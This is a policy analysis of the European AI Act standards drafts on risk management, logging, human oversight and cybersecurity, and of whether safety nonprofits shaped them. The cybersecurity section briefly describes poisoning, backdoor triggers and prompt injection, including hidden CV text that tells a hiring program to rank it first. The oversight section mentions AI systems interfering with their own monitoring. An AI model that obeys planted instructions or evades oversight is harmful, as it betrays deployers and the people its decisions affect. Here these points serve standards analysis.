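Even a well-documented contribution is hard to credit, as the life-cycle feature shows. When the committee adapted the definition of risk management from ISO/IEC Guide 63, it added a reference to the AI system's life cycle, which fits ANEC's request. This is better evidence of influence than SaferAI has for any of the three features. But Article 9 already requires risk management to run through a system's entire life cycle, so the committee might have made the same addition without ANEC.

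SaferAI could strengthen its case without breaching confidentiality by publishing the date Gealy became co-leader and the text of the proposals it submitted. Anyone could then compare those proposals with the Enquiry draft, although only other members of the working group could confirm why a particular sentence stayed in.

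## What does the risk management draft require of AI providers?

The Enquiry draft of prEN 18228 requires a provider to set limits on risk, work out how its AI system could harm people, bring each risk within the limits and keep checking once the system is in use. The draft does not set the limits itself. The provider keeps its plans, estimates and test results in a "risk management file".

The draft has 71 pages, and DIN sells the full text from €173.40. The free sample from iTeh Standards contains the introduction, the scope and most of the definitions, but only the headings of clauses 4 to 12, which hold the requirements. *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), a guide from the German electrical engineering association VDE, describes the process in more detail. VDE published it in February, about ten weeks before the Enquiry opened, and sells consulting on the subject.

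The headings are still informative because they follow those of ISO 14971, the medical device standard, almost one for one and in the same order. JTC 21 added separate clauses on acceptability criteria, testing and the life cycle of an AI system.

| Step | Clause | Pages | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set acceptability criteria | 4.4 | 24–28 | Criteria must be objective; one process for each residual risk, another for the overall risk |
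| Analyse and estimate risks | 6 | 32–40 | Headings on intended purpose, foreseeable misuse, hazards and estimation |
| Evaluate risks | 7 | 40–41 | Heading only; VDE describes a comparison with the criteria |
| Test | 8 | 41–44 | A written test plan; a heading on testing in real-world conditions |
| Control risks | 9 | 44–48 | A hierarchy of controls, then a check of each residual risk |
| Evaluate overall residual risk | 10 | 48–49 | Heading only; VDE adds that an unacceptable result bars the system from the market |
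| Review the process | 11 | 49–50 | Heading only |
| Monitor before and after sale | 12 | 50–53 | Headings on collecting information, reviewing it and acting on it |

### The definitions

A provider has to manage only what the standard defines as harm, so the definitions limit every later clause. The AI Act defines risk but not harm, hazard or state of the art. JTC 21 took the missing definitions from older international documents and noted where it had changed them.

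| Term | Meaning in the draft | AI Act | Change from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | The probability of harm combined with its severity | Same | ISO/IEC Guide 51; no change noted |
| Harm | Injury or damage to people's health, or interference with their fundamental rights | Not defined | Guide 51; rights added, property and environment removed |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | Not defined | Guide 51; notes on cyber threats added |
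| Hazardous situation | A circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard | Not defined | Guide 51; no change noted |
| State of the art | The stage of technical capability reached at a given time, based on consolidated findings | Used but not defined | ISO/IEC Guide 2; note on experimental research added |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Use outside the intended purpose that foreseeable behaviour, or interaction with other systems, could cause | Same | The Act; notes on intent and types of user added |

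The committee changed the definition of harm the most. Under the draft, an "interference" with a right counts as harm even if it causes no loss. For example, a hiring program that rejects someone because of a disability causes harm even if the applicant never learns the reason and finds a better job the next day.

For a safety group, the notes on misuse are probably the most useful additions. They state that misuse can be intentional and that foreseeable behaviour includes the behaviour of every relevant type of user. Without them, a company might argue that deliberate abuse was solely the abuser's responsibility. The quality management draft of October 2025 used the Act's definition without either note. The Act's wording also covers interaction with other AI systems, so a provider has to consider failures that arise only when two systems interact.

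The misuse must still be reasonably foreseeable. A provider could plausibly argue that an entirely new kind of attack was not foreseeable, but the notes on hazards partly close this gap by treating cyber threats as hazards or causes of hazards.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

The draft defines acceptable risk as a level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". In practice, the provider chooses the criteria for acceptable risk. The draft's headings list a policy for setting these criteria under management responsibilities, as ISO 14971 does, so senior managers would presumably have to approve the approach.

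The scope requires "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but specifies no acceptable levels. For a safety group, this is the most serious weakness in the draft, because a company could set a lenient limit, show that its product meets it and claim to have followed the standard.

The standard has to cover recruitment software, exam grading and equipment for power grids, and no single limit would make sense for all of them. Pouget and Zuhdi reported that experts at CEN and CENELEC also doubted they had the authority to set thresholds for fundamental rights. The sentence itself comes almost word for word from ISO 14971, with "providers" in place of "manufacturers", and the medical device industry has worked with it for years.

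JTC 21 borrowed this flexible rule from the medical device sector, where an independent assessor examines the riskier devices before they go on sale and can challenge the manufacturer's criteria. For most of the uses in Annex III of the AI Act, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The rule will therefore apply to many products that get no outside check before sale, which makes the comparison with medical devices less reassuring than it seems.

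The committee also had options between a universal limit and no limits, such as setting a maximum for fatal accidents in certain uses or requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the method it replaces. The free text does not show whether clause 4.4 contains any such rule. Annex D, a single page on "objective evidence" for the criteria, is informative and so imposes no requirements.

The heading of clause 4.4.2 refers to "establishing and updating" the criteria for residual risk. Providers need to be able to update the criteria because a limit may prove too lenient once a system is in use. But a provider that has just failed its own test would also have a motive to relax the limit. A good standard would require a recorded reason for any change and approval from someone outside the product team. The heading alone does not show whether this draft requires either.

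The definitions encourage providers to consult people outside the company but do not require it. They describe consultation as useful for setting criteria and evaluating risks, and they list NGOs, legal representatives and ombudspersons among the "proxies" who can represent affected groups.

An earlier version of the risk management draft, prEN 18228, was more specific about how a provider could check risks to fundamental rights. The quality management draft quotes the 2025 version's definition of "verification", with a note whose suggestions included consulting potentially affected people, asking independent experts for a review and consulting the public bodies that enforce those rights. The May 2026 definition no longer has this note, though the committee may have moved the list into a clause or annex. If the committee deleted it, rights groups lost useful wording, but the note never required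 providers to take these steps.

### A worked example: an electricity grid

The Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the supply of electricity. Suppose a company sells a system that forecasts demand and recommends which power lines to switch on or off. Operators in a regional control room decide whether to follow each recommendation. The numbers below are invented.

The provider first sets two criteria: no single hazard may cause a fatal accident more than once in 1,000 years, and all the hazards together may cause no more than 1.5 fatal accidents in that time.

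Next comes risk analysis. The draft separates a "risk scenario" from the hazard behind it and the hazardous situation it leads to, and Annex B illustrates how they relate. Here is one chain:

- **Hazard:** the system underestimates demand on extremely cold nights, because its training data contain few of them.
- **Risk scenario:** on such a night it recommends switching off a line that the grid needs. An operator agrees, the remaining lines overload and the power fails.
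- **Hazardous situation:** thousands of homes have no heating, and some residents depend on electric medical equipment.
- **Harm:** someone dies.

Writing out the chain of events from a bad forecast to a death gives the provider four places to intervene instead of one. It can improve the forecast, block the dangerous recommendation, help the operator notice it or make sure that vulnerable residents have backup power. The last is probably beyond the provider's control, and Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

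Annex A gives examples of such chains in a table of about five pages. The working group removed a much fuller risk catalogue from the standard, and Portail Qualité now lists it as a separate technical report under development. A provider following the May 2026 draft therefore has some examples but no catalogue of known AI risks to check its own list against. An inexperienced company could follow every step and still miss a hazard that specialists would have recognised.

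To estimate the risk, the provider multiplies the probabilities along the chain. It expects two extremely cold nights a year. On each one there is a 1 in 10 chance of an unsafe recommendation, a 1 in 4 chance that the operator accepts it and causes a blackout, and a 1 in 5 chance that the blackout kills someone:

2 × 1/10 × 1/4 × 1/5 = 0.01 fatal accidents a year, or one in 100 years.

In the evaluation step, the provider compares the risk with the limit of one in 1,000 years and finds that it is ten times too high. The provider now has to reduce the risk, and it tries two measures in turn.

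| | Before controls | After a design change | After adding an automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely cold nights a year | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of an unsafe recommendation reaching the operator | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 250 |
| Chance that the operator accepts it and causes a blackout | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 |
| Chance that the blackout kills someone | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 |
| Expected fatal accidents | One in 100 years | One in 500 years | One in 2,500 years |
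| Within the limit of one in 1,000 years? | No | No | Yes |

### Testing the estimate

The result depends on the accuracy of the probabilities, which the provider has to obtain. Clause 8 deals with testing. The draft defines a test plan as a written document in the risk management file, and its definition of a test item includes design specifications and user guides. According to VDE, tests should find critical risks early and confirm that the system stays within defined limits. The Act also requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined beforehand.

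This is difficult for rare events. With two extremely cold nights a year, a decade of records gives the provider only 20 nights to test on. Even if the system makes no unsafe recommendation on any of them, its true failure rate could be as high as about 14% (at 95% confidence). To support the claimed rate of 1 in 250, the provider would need about 750 such nights without a failure. It would have to simulate most of them, and the result would depend on how realistic the simulation was.

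Testing in real-world conditions would be of limited help. The provider could run the system in a live control room without letting operators act on its advice, but might wait years for enough cold nights. The draft also defines informed consent for participants in such tests, a concept that suits a trial of recruitment software better than a test on an entire region's electricity supply.

An honest provider would therefore report a range instead of a single figure. If the true rate of unsafe recommendations after both controls were 1 in 50 rather than 1 in 250, fatal accidents would occur once in 500 years and the system would fail. The draft's definition of severity does not require numbers, and the freely available text does not show whether the clause on estimation requires providers to report their uncertainty. SaferAI's research on quantifying risk would be directly useful here.

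### Controlling the risk

Clause 9 contains a "hierarchy of risk control". VDE describes three levels: a provider should first make the design itself safe, then add protective measures and rely on information and training for users only as a last resort. The grid company follows this order. It retrains the system with more data from cold nights, then adds separate software that blocks any recommendation likely to overload a line. It also trains the operators, but claims no reduction in risk for this because tired people make mistakes during emergencies. (A separate draft covers human oversight.)

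The hierarchy prevents companies from taking the familiar shortcut of leaving a dangerous feature in place and putting a warning in the manual. Article 9 of the Act lists design first, then mitigation and control measures, then information and training, and it reserves mitigation and control measures for risks that the provider cannot eliminate. The standard turns this into a procedure with a clause on how to apply it. VDE presents the hierarchy as the standard's addition because it reads Article 9 as giving no order of priority, but this understates what the Act already contains.

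The draft's headings do not show when a provider can stop reducing risk. The grid system meets its limit at one fatal accident in 2,500 years. Suppose another week of work would improve that to one in 5,000. Under a simple pass mark, the provider could stop without doing that work. But Article 9 requires design measures to eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible, which suggests that the provider should do it. Which approach the draft takes could affect safety more than the wording of any definition.

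ISO 14971 also has two clauses with no matching heading in the JTC 21 draft. One concerns new risks that control measures create. For instance, the grid company's automatic check might block an unusual switching operation that operators need in an emergency. The draft may deal with this under "completeness of risk control", where a provider would look for it.

The other clause lets a medical device manufacturer weigh benefits against a risk that exceeds its criteria. If a heart implant is still too risky after all practicable improvements, the manufacturer may be able to show that the medical benefit justifies selling it. The AI draft has no heading for such an analysis. If the text also omits the analysis, a provider could not excuse a failed test by arguing that its system saves money or helps most users, and the draft would be stricter than the medical device standard it is modelled on.

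### The overall risk and the years after sale

After checking each residual risk, the provider has to judge them together. Suppose the grid system has five hazards, and each could cause a fatal accident once in 2,500 years. Each passes the individual limit, but together they would cause two fatal accidents in 1,000 years, which is more than the overall limit of 1.5. The provider may not put the system on the market until it has reduced at least two of the risks further, because eliminating only one would still leave 1.6 fatal accidents in 1,000 years.

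Following Article 9, the draft requires both the residual risk for each hazard and the overall residual risk to be acceptable. Without the overall test, a provider could split one large risk into many small ones and approve them all. The draft goes further than Article 9 by requiring separate processes for setting the criteria for individual and overall risk.

Adding up individual risk estimates works only when the hazards are independent and rare. On a power grid, one cold night could cause a bad forecast, a communications failure and a staff shortage at the same time. The combined risk might be much greater than the sum of the individual estimates. The clause on overall residual risk is about a page long, which leaves little room for methods to handle such combinations.

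VDE expects the provider to review its risk management before sale and regularly afterwards, and to document the results. Once the system is in use, the provider has to collect information, review it and act on it. The post-market stage, as the draft defines it, runs from installation to decommissioning and includes repairs and modifications.

Suppose that after three winters the grid company finds eight dangerously cold nights a year instead of two, partly because more homes now use electric heat pumps. The software has not changed, but the expected rate of fatal accidents has risen from one in 2,500 years to one in 625. The system no longer meets the limit, so the company has to improve it or restrict its use. A certificate based only on tests before sale would not have reflected this increase in risk.

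The provider depends on logs to notice such changes. The draft relies on only one other standard for its requirements, prEN 18229-1, but cites it by an old title from when it also covered transparency and human oversight. The committee will have to correct the reference before publication. If the risk management clauses also depend on the rules for transparency and oversight, the committee will have to add references to two other documents that are still in development.

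### Risks to fundamental rights

The calculation in the grid example doesn't work well for risks to rights. Suppose the same system also recommends which districts lose power during a shortage, and learns to choose areas where few people complain. Many of those areas are poor. The provider can count the power cuts, but it has no accepted scale for measuring how unfair the pattern is.

Prinzie raised this problem in a StandICT.eu discussion group post, *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, using the example of a student whom an AI system wrongly refuses a place on a course. Prinzie added that a system's benefits typically cannot compensate for infringing a right. The only person to reply recommended combining technical, legal and ethical perspectives but did not name a method for setting a limit.

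The draft contains definitions and five pages of guidance in Annex C. It distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows people to interfere with under certain conditions. The prohibition of torture is a standard example of an absolute right, and privacy of a qualified one. No level of interference with an absolute right is acceptable, so a provider that identified any would have to eliminate it.

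The subheadings in DIN's *Risikomanagement für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) show that the annex also covers who has a legal duty to respect fundamental rights and how to assess the extent of an interference. The draft explains that some rights bind only states, while others also bind private companies. Article 9 requires providers to manage risks to fundamental rights without making this distinction. Providers might still take the draft to mean that they can ignore rights that bind only states, which would be a mistake at least for systems that public authorities use.

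Annex C is informative, so a provider can follow the standard without using the annex's method. This may be the most the committee could responsibly do, since a weak binding rule might have given companies legal protection for practices that a court would later condemn. But the draft's guidance is therefore voluntary where providers have the least experience.

### Damage that does not affect people

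In the draft, damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure counts as harm only when it can injure people, damage their health or interfere with their rights. If the grid system's bad advice destroyed a €10 million transformer but other equipment kept the power on, the loss itself would not count as harm. An oil spill from the transformer that killed fish but could not affect anyone's health would not count either.

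The phrase "can result in" makes this less restrictive, because the provider does not have to show that anyone was hurt. A careful provider would include the loss of a transformer, since it often reduces the spare capacity that protects the public. Most serious attacks on infrastructure would also qualify. The main exclusions are ecological damage with no clear effect on people and purely financial losses.

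JTC 21's original proposal, which BSI posted for comment, also covered effects on organisations, the market and society. The best defence of the narrower draft is that it follows Article 9, the provision it is meant to support. Article 9 refers to health, safety and fundamental rights and does not mention the environment separately. A critic can reply that Article 1 includes environmental protection, democracy and the rule of law in the Act's purpose.

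The narrow definition also makes the draft inconsistent. The draft copies its definition of a "serious incident" from the Act, which includes serious harm to property or the environment, and any serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. But the word "harm" in that definition refers back to the draft's general definition, from which the committee had removed damage to property and the environment. A provider could have to report an oil spill to the authorities as a serious incident even though its risk management process had never required it to consider oil spills. The committee could fix this during the revision by adding serious incidents to the list of outcomes that providers must analyse.

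### The state of the art

The provider must take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art" when deciding whether its system is suitable for the market. According to a note in the draft, this means what people in the field currently accept as good practice, and "does not necessarily imply the latest scientific research still in an experimental stage".

Safety researchers have reason to object, because many methods for finding dangerous behaviour in the newest AI models are still experimental, and a provider could follow the standard without using them. If few companies test for a certain danger, ignoring it can also be generally accepted practice, and the standard then gives companies no reason to start testing for it.

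The limitation has a sound purpose. A method that works in one laboratory may give different results elsewhere, and an inspector could not fairly fail a company for omitting it. The Act also uses the phrase "generally acknowledged state of the art", and under a similar note in ISO 14971, manufacturers need not adopt the most technologically advanced solution. The draft, prEN 18228, allows providers to use experimental methods but does not require them to, and the requirement becomes stricter as methods mature.

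How much this matters depends on the product. For the grid forecaster, engineers have decades of experience with overloads and established ways of detecting unusual input data. A system built on a language model released a few months ago may have capabilities that nobody has studied for long, so its provider has few "consolidated findings" to apply. A clause requiring providers to justify their choice when established methods are inadequate would answer much of the objection. The free text neither contains such a clause nor rules one out.

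### The Enquiry

Serbia's standards body, ISS (2026), recorded the Enquiry as a twelve-week ballot starting on 7 May 2026, which would have ended on 30 July. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* also gives the end of July as the closing date.

National consultations closed before the European one so that each country could prepare its position. People could comment until 30 June in Greece and until 9 July in Finland, according to SFS (2026), the Finnish standards body.

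Germany's timetable is harder to explain because DIN withdrew an English-only edition dated June 2026 and did not open the bilingual edition for comment until September. If the European ballot closed on schedule, comments on the bilingual edition arrived after Germany had voted and could influence the text only if the committee was still revising it. CEN may instead have extended or repeated the Enquiry once translations were ready, but the catalogue entries list no second ballot.

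By early December 2026, neither the result of the vote nor the comments from the Enquiry had become public, so it is unknown whether any country asked for acceptable risk levels, a broader definition of harm or stronger rules on consultation.

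## What do the trustworthiness and cybersecurity drafts contain, and did safety nonprofits shape them?

The risk management draft leaves several important safeguards to other standards. The trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229, covers logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and prEN 18282 covers cybersecurity. These safeguards matter most for AI systems that act without waiting for a person, because they determine how people would notice a failure and whether they could still stop it. No public source credits SaferAI or any other AI safety nonprofit with a clause in these drafts. The closest documented contribution came from Equinet, the network of equality bodies, which submitted documents on human oversight.

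### How one standard became five

JTC 21 first planned a single trustworthiness standard. Under the proposal, which BSI posted for comment, the standard would contain "high-level horizontal requirements", meaning general rules for AI systems in every sector. The committee circulated a working draft to national experts on 12 November 2024 and gave them four weeks to comment. StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024) describes the draft as an "entry point" to more detailed standards on subjects such as accuracy, logging and cybersecurity.

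Working Group 4 split the single standard in two because work on some subjects went faster than on others. ETUC reported the split in September 2025. Logging, transparency and human oversight went into the part that was further along, and accuracy and robustness into the other. The group was short of people for the second part. In StandICT.eu's undated appeal *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a contributor wrote that "we are urgently looking for experts".

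In December 2025, according to ETUC, the committee expected to open the Enquiry on the first part on 23 January 2026 and on the second on 11 February. Neither text was sent out in that form. By 11 March the Serbian standards body had registered a part 3 on transparency and human oversight (ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026)), so logging had presumably become a separate part. Transparency and human oversight were in separate parts by July. Accuracy and robustness became parts 4 and 5, which DIN records as new projects begun on 4 August.

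| Part | Subject | Article served | Enquiry, as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Opened 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | No opening date public; German draft edition dated January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | British version out for comment on 30 July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | 15 | No draft listed |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | 15 | No draft listed |

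Some sources still list prEN 18229-2 as a robustness standard, but the number now belongs to a standard on a different subject. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives that part the title "Accuracy and robustness", although the description underneath refers to transparency. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, lists prEN 18229-2 as a key reference under development in its guide to robustness, so a company that follows the guide today will end up with the wrong standard.

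No public document explains the later splits. Splitting lets the Commission cite a finished part without waiting for the others, which would give providers a presumption of conformity for that article sooner. The history of accuracy and robustness is harder to explain. In February 2026 ETUC reported that the working group had reviewed the last requests for reconsideration in late January and was about to send its final version to the Commission. Six months later both subjects were new projects with no listed draft. The Commission checks every draft before the Enquiry and may have found this one inadequate, but that is a guess.

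The pace was hard on small organisations. The editor's answers to comments on the first part went out in December 2025. Experts had until 4 January to request reconsideration, and the group discussed the requests on 7 and 9 January. A nonprofit with one expert would have had to read the revised text over Christmas. In early January, another working group held a three-day workshop in Delft on the bias and dataset drafts.

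### What a system has to record

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the catalogue page for the logging draft, includes a free sample with the definitions and the first requirements. Clause 5.2 requires an AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life cycle. An event is a change of state or circumstances, and a note extends this to an expected change that does not happen. In an electricity grid's control room, that would include a temperature sensor that stops updating. The draft's other examples include changes in inputs, performance, prediction accuracy, use of computing power, security status and data quality.

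The logs should reveal when the system could present a risk or has changed so much that its original assessment no longer holds. They should also support the provider's monitoring after sale and help the deployer follow the system's operation. Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, has its own section, with headings on the period of use, the reference database, the input data and the people who review matches.

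According to a note on "traceability", the logs should allow an authority or the provider to reconstruct enough of the system's behaviour to verify that it was operating in conformity with the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This would help an accident investigator check whether an update had changed the software.

The required level of traceability depends on the possible harm. The provider checks the characteristics of the hazardous situations it has identified against a table, which adds requirements for some of them. The first row covers situations where any of the associated harm is irreversible. For these, the provider must ensure that the logs last until the harm can be identified and attributed. The free sample ends partway through this row, so the other characteristics that trigger extra requirements are not public.

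This rule could make a large difference because the AI Act only requires logs to be kept for at least six months. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to rank emergency patients by urgency, and one of them dies after a long wait. If an inquest first raises doubts about the ranking two years later, logs kept for six months would no longer exist. Under the draft, the provider would have to plan for that delay because death is irreversible.

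The extra retention depends on the provider having identified the hazardous situation, so a company that overlooked a danger in its risk analysis would have no reason under this rule to keep the relevant logs. The draft acknowledges that providers will not always identify risks before sale, and it has a heading on "continual reassessment of events to log", but reassessment can't restore deleted logs.

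The freely available text also does not make clear how much an autonomous system must record about its own actions. The definition of an event is broad enough to include every command the system sends, but the examples in clause 5.1 are mostly about the system's inputs and performance, and none mentions an action it takes. The detailed requirements are in clause 5.5, and only that clause's headings are public.

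Some of the missing detail is in an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which providers will need to apply the European one. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the international draft calls for logging during normal operation, during automated checks and when people intervene. It covers error codes, failed operations, retries and fallback measures. An operator's decision to override the system would therefore be logged if the final text keeps that rule.

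CEN's catalogue lists 30 May 2027 as the forecast publication date for the logging standard, two months after the date for the risk management standard. The logging draft relies on the risk management standard for its definitions of harm and hazard.

### Can a person still intervene?

The human oversight draft has 29 pages. DIN sells it from €105.20 and took comments from the German public until 7 October 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes the draft's full table of contents for free, which shows the subjects covered but not the requirements.

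Many of the headings follow Article 14 of the Act, which requires that people be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output and stop the system in a safe state. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. The committee added headings on topics that Article 14 does not spell out: how quickly a person has to react, what happens when real-time intervention is technically infeasible, "overload and conflict", and testing for automation bias.

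Reaction time matters because a stop button is useless if the damage happens before anyone can press it. Suppose the grid system from the previous section operates the switches itself instead of recommending which lines to switch off. It opens one by mistake, and the remaining lines will overload in 20 seconds. An operator needs 5 seconds to notice the alarm, 30 to understand it and 10 to close the switch, for a total of 45. Even excellent operators could not provide effective human oversight of this decision.

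A provider in that position has to find another safeguard, such as separate software that blocks dangerous switching or a forced delay before the system acts. The draft at least has a heading on infeasible intervention, which makes the problem hard to ignore. For a safety group, the important question is whether the clause requires an equally strong safeguard or only a record that intervention was impossible, and the table of contents doesn't show which.

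The draft sorts oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. In the grid example, the first two would come too late to prevent the overload. Retrospective review would still help with slower problems. If the system repeatedly cut power to the same poor districts, someone reading a month of records could notice the pattern even though each decision looked reasonable.

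Clause 5.7 has a heading for each of four functions, and greater autonomy affects them differently:

- **Disregard:** ignoring an output works when the system only gives advice. Once it acts on its own, there may be nothing left to ignore.
- **Override:** an operator can replace the system's decision, provided there is time before it takes effect.
- **Reverse:** an operator can close a switch again, but cannot undo a death during the blackout.
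- **Safe state transition:** the system stops in a condition that is not itself dangerous. For a grid, this may mean handing over to manual control, since switching everything off would cause the blackout that the operators want to avoid.

Testing under the automation bias heading could directly affect risk estimates. The earlier grid example assumed a 1 in 4 chance that an operator would accept an unsafe recommendation and cause a blackout. A provider could check this assumption by planting unsafe recommendations in training exercises. If operators accepted 30 out of 40, and each acceptance would have caused a blackout, the chance would be 3 in 4. The expected rate of fatal accidents would then rise from one in 2,500 years to one in 833 years, above the system's limit of one in 1,000 years.

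Another section covers measures that the provider leaves to the deployer and includes a heading on "limitations on residual risk". Without such limits, a provider could make its product look acceptable by assuming that every customer will always have alert, well-trained staff on duty. These limits are also not public.

The draft's most specific headings concern remote biometric identification and include the technical prevention of unreviewed identifications and the independence of reviewers. They reflect Article 14, which requires two people to separately verify a match from most such systems before anyone acts on it. No heading deals with a system that interferes with its own monitoring, a central concern in AI safety research. The clauses on risk scenarios might cover such interference, but only if the provider identifies it as a risk.

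### Accuracy and robustness

There is almost no text to assess on these two subjects. The public description of part 4, in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, contains little beyond the statement that the part will provide terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on accuracy. Working Group 3 has been preparing methods for evaluating computer vision, and ISO and IEC are leading similar work on language processing. A system that forecasts electricity demand falls into neither category, so its provider would depend heavily on the general standard.

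Robustness is the more serious gap for safety groups because it concerns how a system behaves when conditions differ from those in its tests. Article 3 of the Act does not define the term. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines the difficulty of applying Article 15 in light of machine learning research, and is meant to help standards drafters connect the law's terms with those researchers use.

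*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that nobody can assess a system's robustness until the provider specifies which aspect of performance should remain stable and which disturbances the system must withstand. The grid forecaster might cope well with a faulty sensor but fail on an exceptionally cold night, and a test that adds random noise to the sensor data would not reveal that failure. The paper found that the planned standards focused on general coverage and did not yet offer enough detail for providers to choose suitable tests, even though the Commission's request recognises the need for a range of technical options.

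The committee has a reason to keep its standard general, since it has to apply to every high-risk system and a fixed list of disturbances would soon be incomplete. *Lost in Vagueness* proposes several layers of standards, with more specific documents building on the general one. But the committee was already struggling to find experts for one document, and this approach would require more.

Feedback loops have the same problem. Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning after sale to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Suppose the grid system cuts power to a district during a shortage. The meters then record low consumption, and a system that learns from those records may underestimate how much electricity the district needs, making it a candidate for the next cut. No public European draft shows how providers should test for this. With parts 4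 and 5 only begun in August 2026, companies may have to apply the law without a standard on either subject.

### Attacks on the system

Much more detail is public about the cybersecurity draft. In September 2025 ETUC expected it to go out for consultation shortly, but the Commission then reviewed the text and asked for improvements, and the drafting team carried out what ETUC called a "comprehensive redrafting exercise". The Enquiry opened on 7 May 2026. CEN forecasts publication on 12 January 2027, earlier than for the risk management or logging standards.

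The draft covers only dangers specific to AI and leaves ordinary computer security to existing standards. It groups the dangers into five families:

| Danger | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | An attacker manipulates data that the system learns from or retrieves | Fake records teach a hiring program to favour one university |
| Model poisoning | An attacker tampers with the model itself or with a pre-trained component | A downloaded model contains a hidden trigger |
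| Model evasion | An attacker crafts inputs that cause a mistake | A patterned sticker makes a camera misread a sign |
| Confidentiality attacks | An attacker extracts training data, model parameters or hidden instructions | Repeated queries allow a competitor to copy the model |
| Model flaws | An attacker exploits a weakness in the model's design or implementation | A missing limit on inputs causes unintended behaviour |

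For each family, the draft has headings on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem. "Control" means limiting the consequences over time. For example, a company that discovers poisoned training data may need to restrict its system for weeks while it retrains the model.

The definitions also include prompt injection, in which an attacker gives instructions to a system that works with language. In the indirect form, the attacker hides the instructions in material that the system reads later. For example, an applicant could put invisible text in a CV telling a hiring program to rank the CV first. The danger is greater when the system can send emails or change records, because the hidden text can then trigger those actions. The draft's separate section on threats to generative AI, including language models, is only about a page long, although other clauses may also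 apply to these systems.

Clause 11 covers testing, with headings on resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, leaks of confidential information, red-teaming, and what the tester should assume the attacker knows. That assumption can decide the result, because a system may withstand an outsider who can only submit queries but fail against someone with a copy of the model.

The scope states that the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. But the section on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, and the introduction states that some techniques are not mature or available for every type of system. Where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", a provider may use another measure if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. This is a sensible compromise, because an inspector can read the justification and challenge it. However,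 the principle appears in the introduction, and introductions to European standards impose no requirements, so its practical effect depends on the later clauses.

The draft also defines risk in two ways. It copies the Act's definition, which concerns harm to people, but defines "cybersecurity risk" as potential loss or disruption from an incident affecting an AI system. A note to the second definition refers to "harm to an organization", the kind of risk the risk management draft excludes. A provider guided by the cybersecurity definition might spend more on preventing the theft of its model than on detecting poisoned data that leads to unfair rejections. A clause on how accepting cybersecurity risk relates to the system's other risk controls may resolve this, but only the clause's heading is available for free.

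The draft's main limitation for a safety nonprofit is its focus on resilience against "unauthorized third parties". Harm from a system that learned the wrong objective, with no attacker involved, falls mostly under the risk management and robustness standards. Some providers may also bypass the cybersecurity standard, since the 2026 amendment to the Act offers another route through the Cyber Resilience Act.

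### Which nonprofits took part?

The evidence mostly shows who had access to the drafts or attended meetings. For example, ANEC had experts in every working group, so it could follow both the trustworthiness and cybersecurity drafts.

| Organisation | Documented involvement | Draft concerned |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Attended the November 2025 plenary in national delegations | None specified |
| ANEC | Had experts in every working group | All, but no specific contribution documented |
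| Equinet | Submitted documents and attended the plenary | Human oversight |
| ETUC | Attended the plenary; its newsletter invited contributions from civil society | Logging, transparency and human oversight |
| 5Rights Foundation | Attended the plenary | None specified |
| ForHumanity | Attended the plenary | None specified |
| Algorithm Audit | None documented for these drafts | None specified |

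None of these organisations is on record as having changed a specific clause in prEN 18282 or any part of prEN 18229. The case for influence is strongest for Equinet, which is known to have submitted material on the subject of one draft. But nobody has published that material alongside the oversight text, and neither ETUC nor the table of contents shows which of its proposals the group accepted.

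The safety content of the oversight draft does not prove that a safety nonprofit was involved either. The four intervention functions come from the Act. Control room designers have long had to consider how much time an operator needs to respond to an alarm, so the heading on reaction time could easily have come from industry. The content of the cybersecurity draft is also not proof of nonprofit involvement, since the draft takes several of its definitions from international standards on information security.

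SaferAI may have commented through a national body, and confidentiality rules would keep that from public view. But the evidence that it influenced these drafts is weaker than for risk management, where James Gealy held a named role. The people publicly linked to the accuracy part are three StandICT fellows: Patrick Bezombes and Enrico Panai from France, and Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug, who also worked on the risk management draft. On cybersecurity, ETUC reported that COBALT, an EU-funded research project on security certification, had obtained liaison status.

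ETUC's experience suggests that even established organisations struggle to change a standard's text. In slides for a January 2026 event, published by CEN and CENELEC (2026), it said that "influencing content of a standard is challenging" and that only "professional" standardisers could afford to take part. It described its right to give a formal opinion as nice to have but with "limited teeth", and rarely used it. ETUC also said it did not have 34 experts to place in the 34 national delegations. SaferAI is much smaller and has no comparable right.

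The accuracy and robustness parts probably offer safety nonprofits their best remaining chance to influence this group of standards. The projects are new, the subjects are close to AI safety research, and the drafters have already appealed for experts. A nonprofit with workable tests for unfamiliar conditions or feedback loops could contribute them before the Enquiry, while the working group can still change the text easily.

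## How did the Commission and the deadlines affect the texts?

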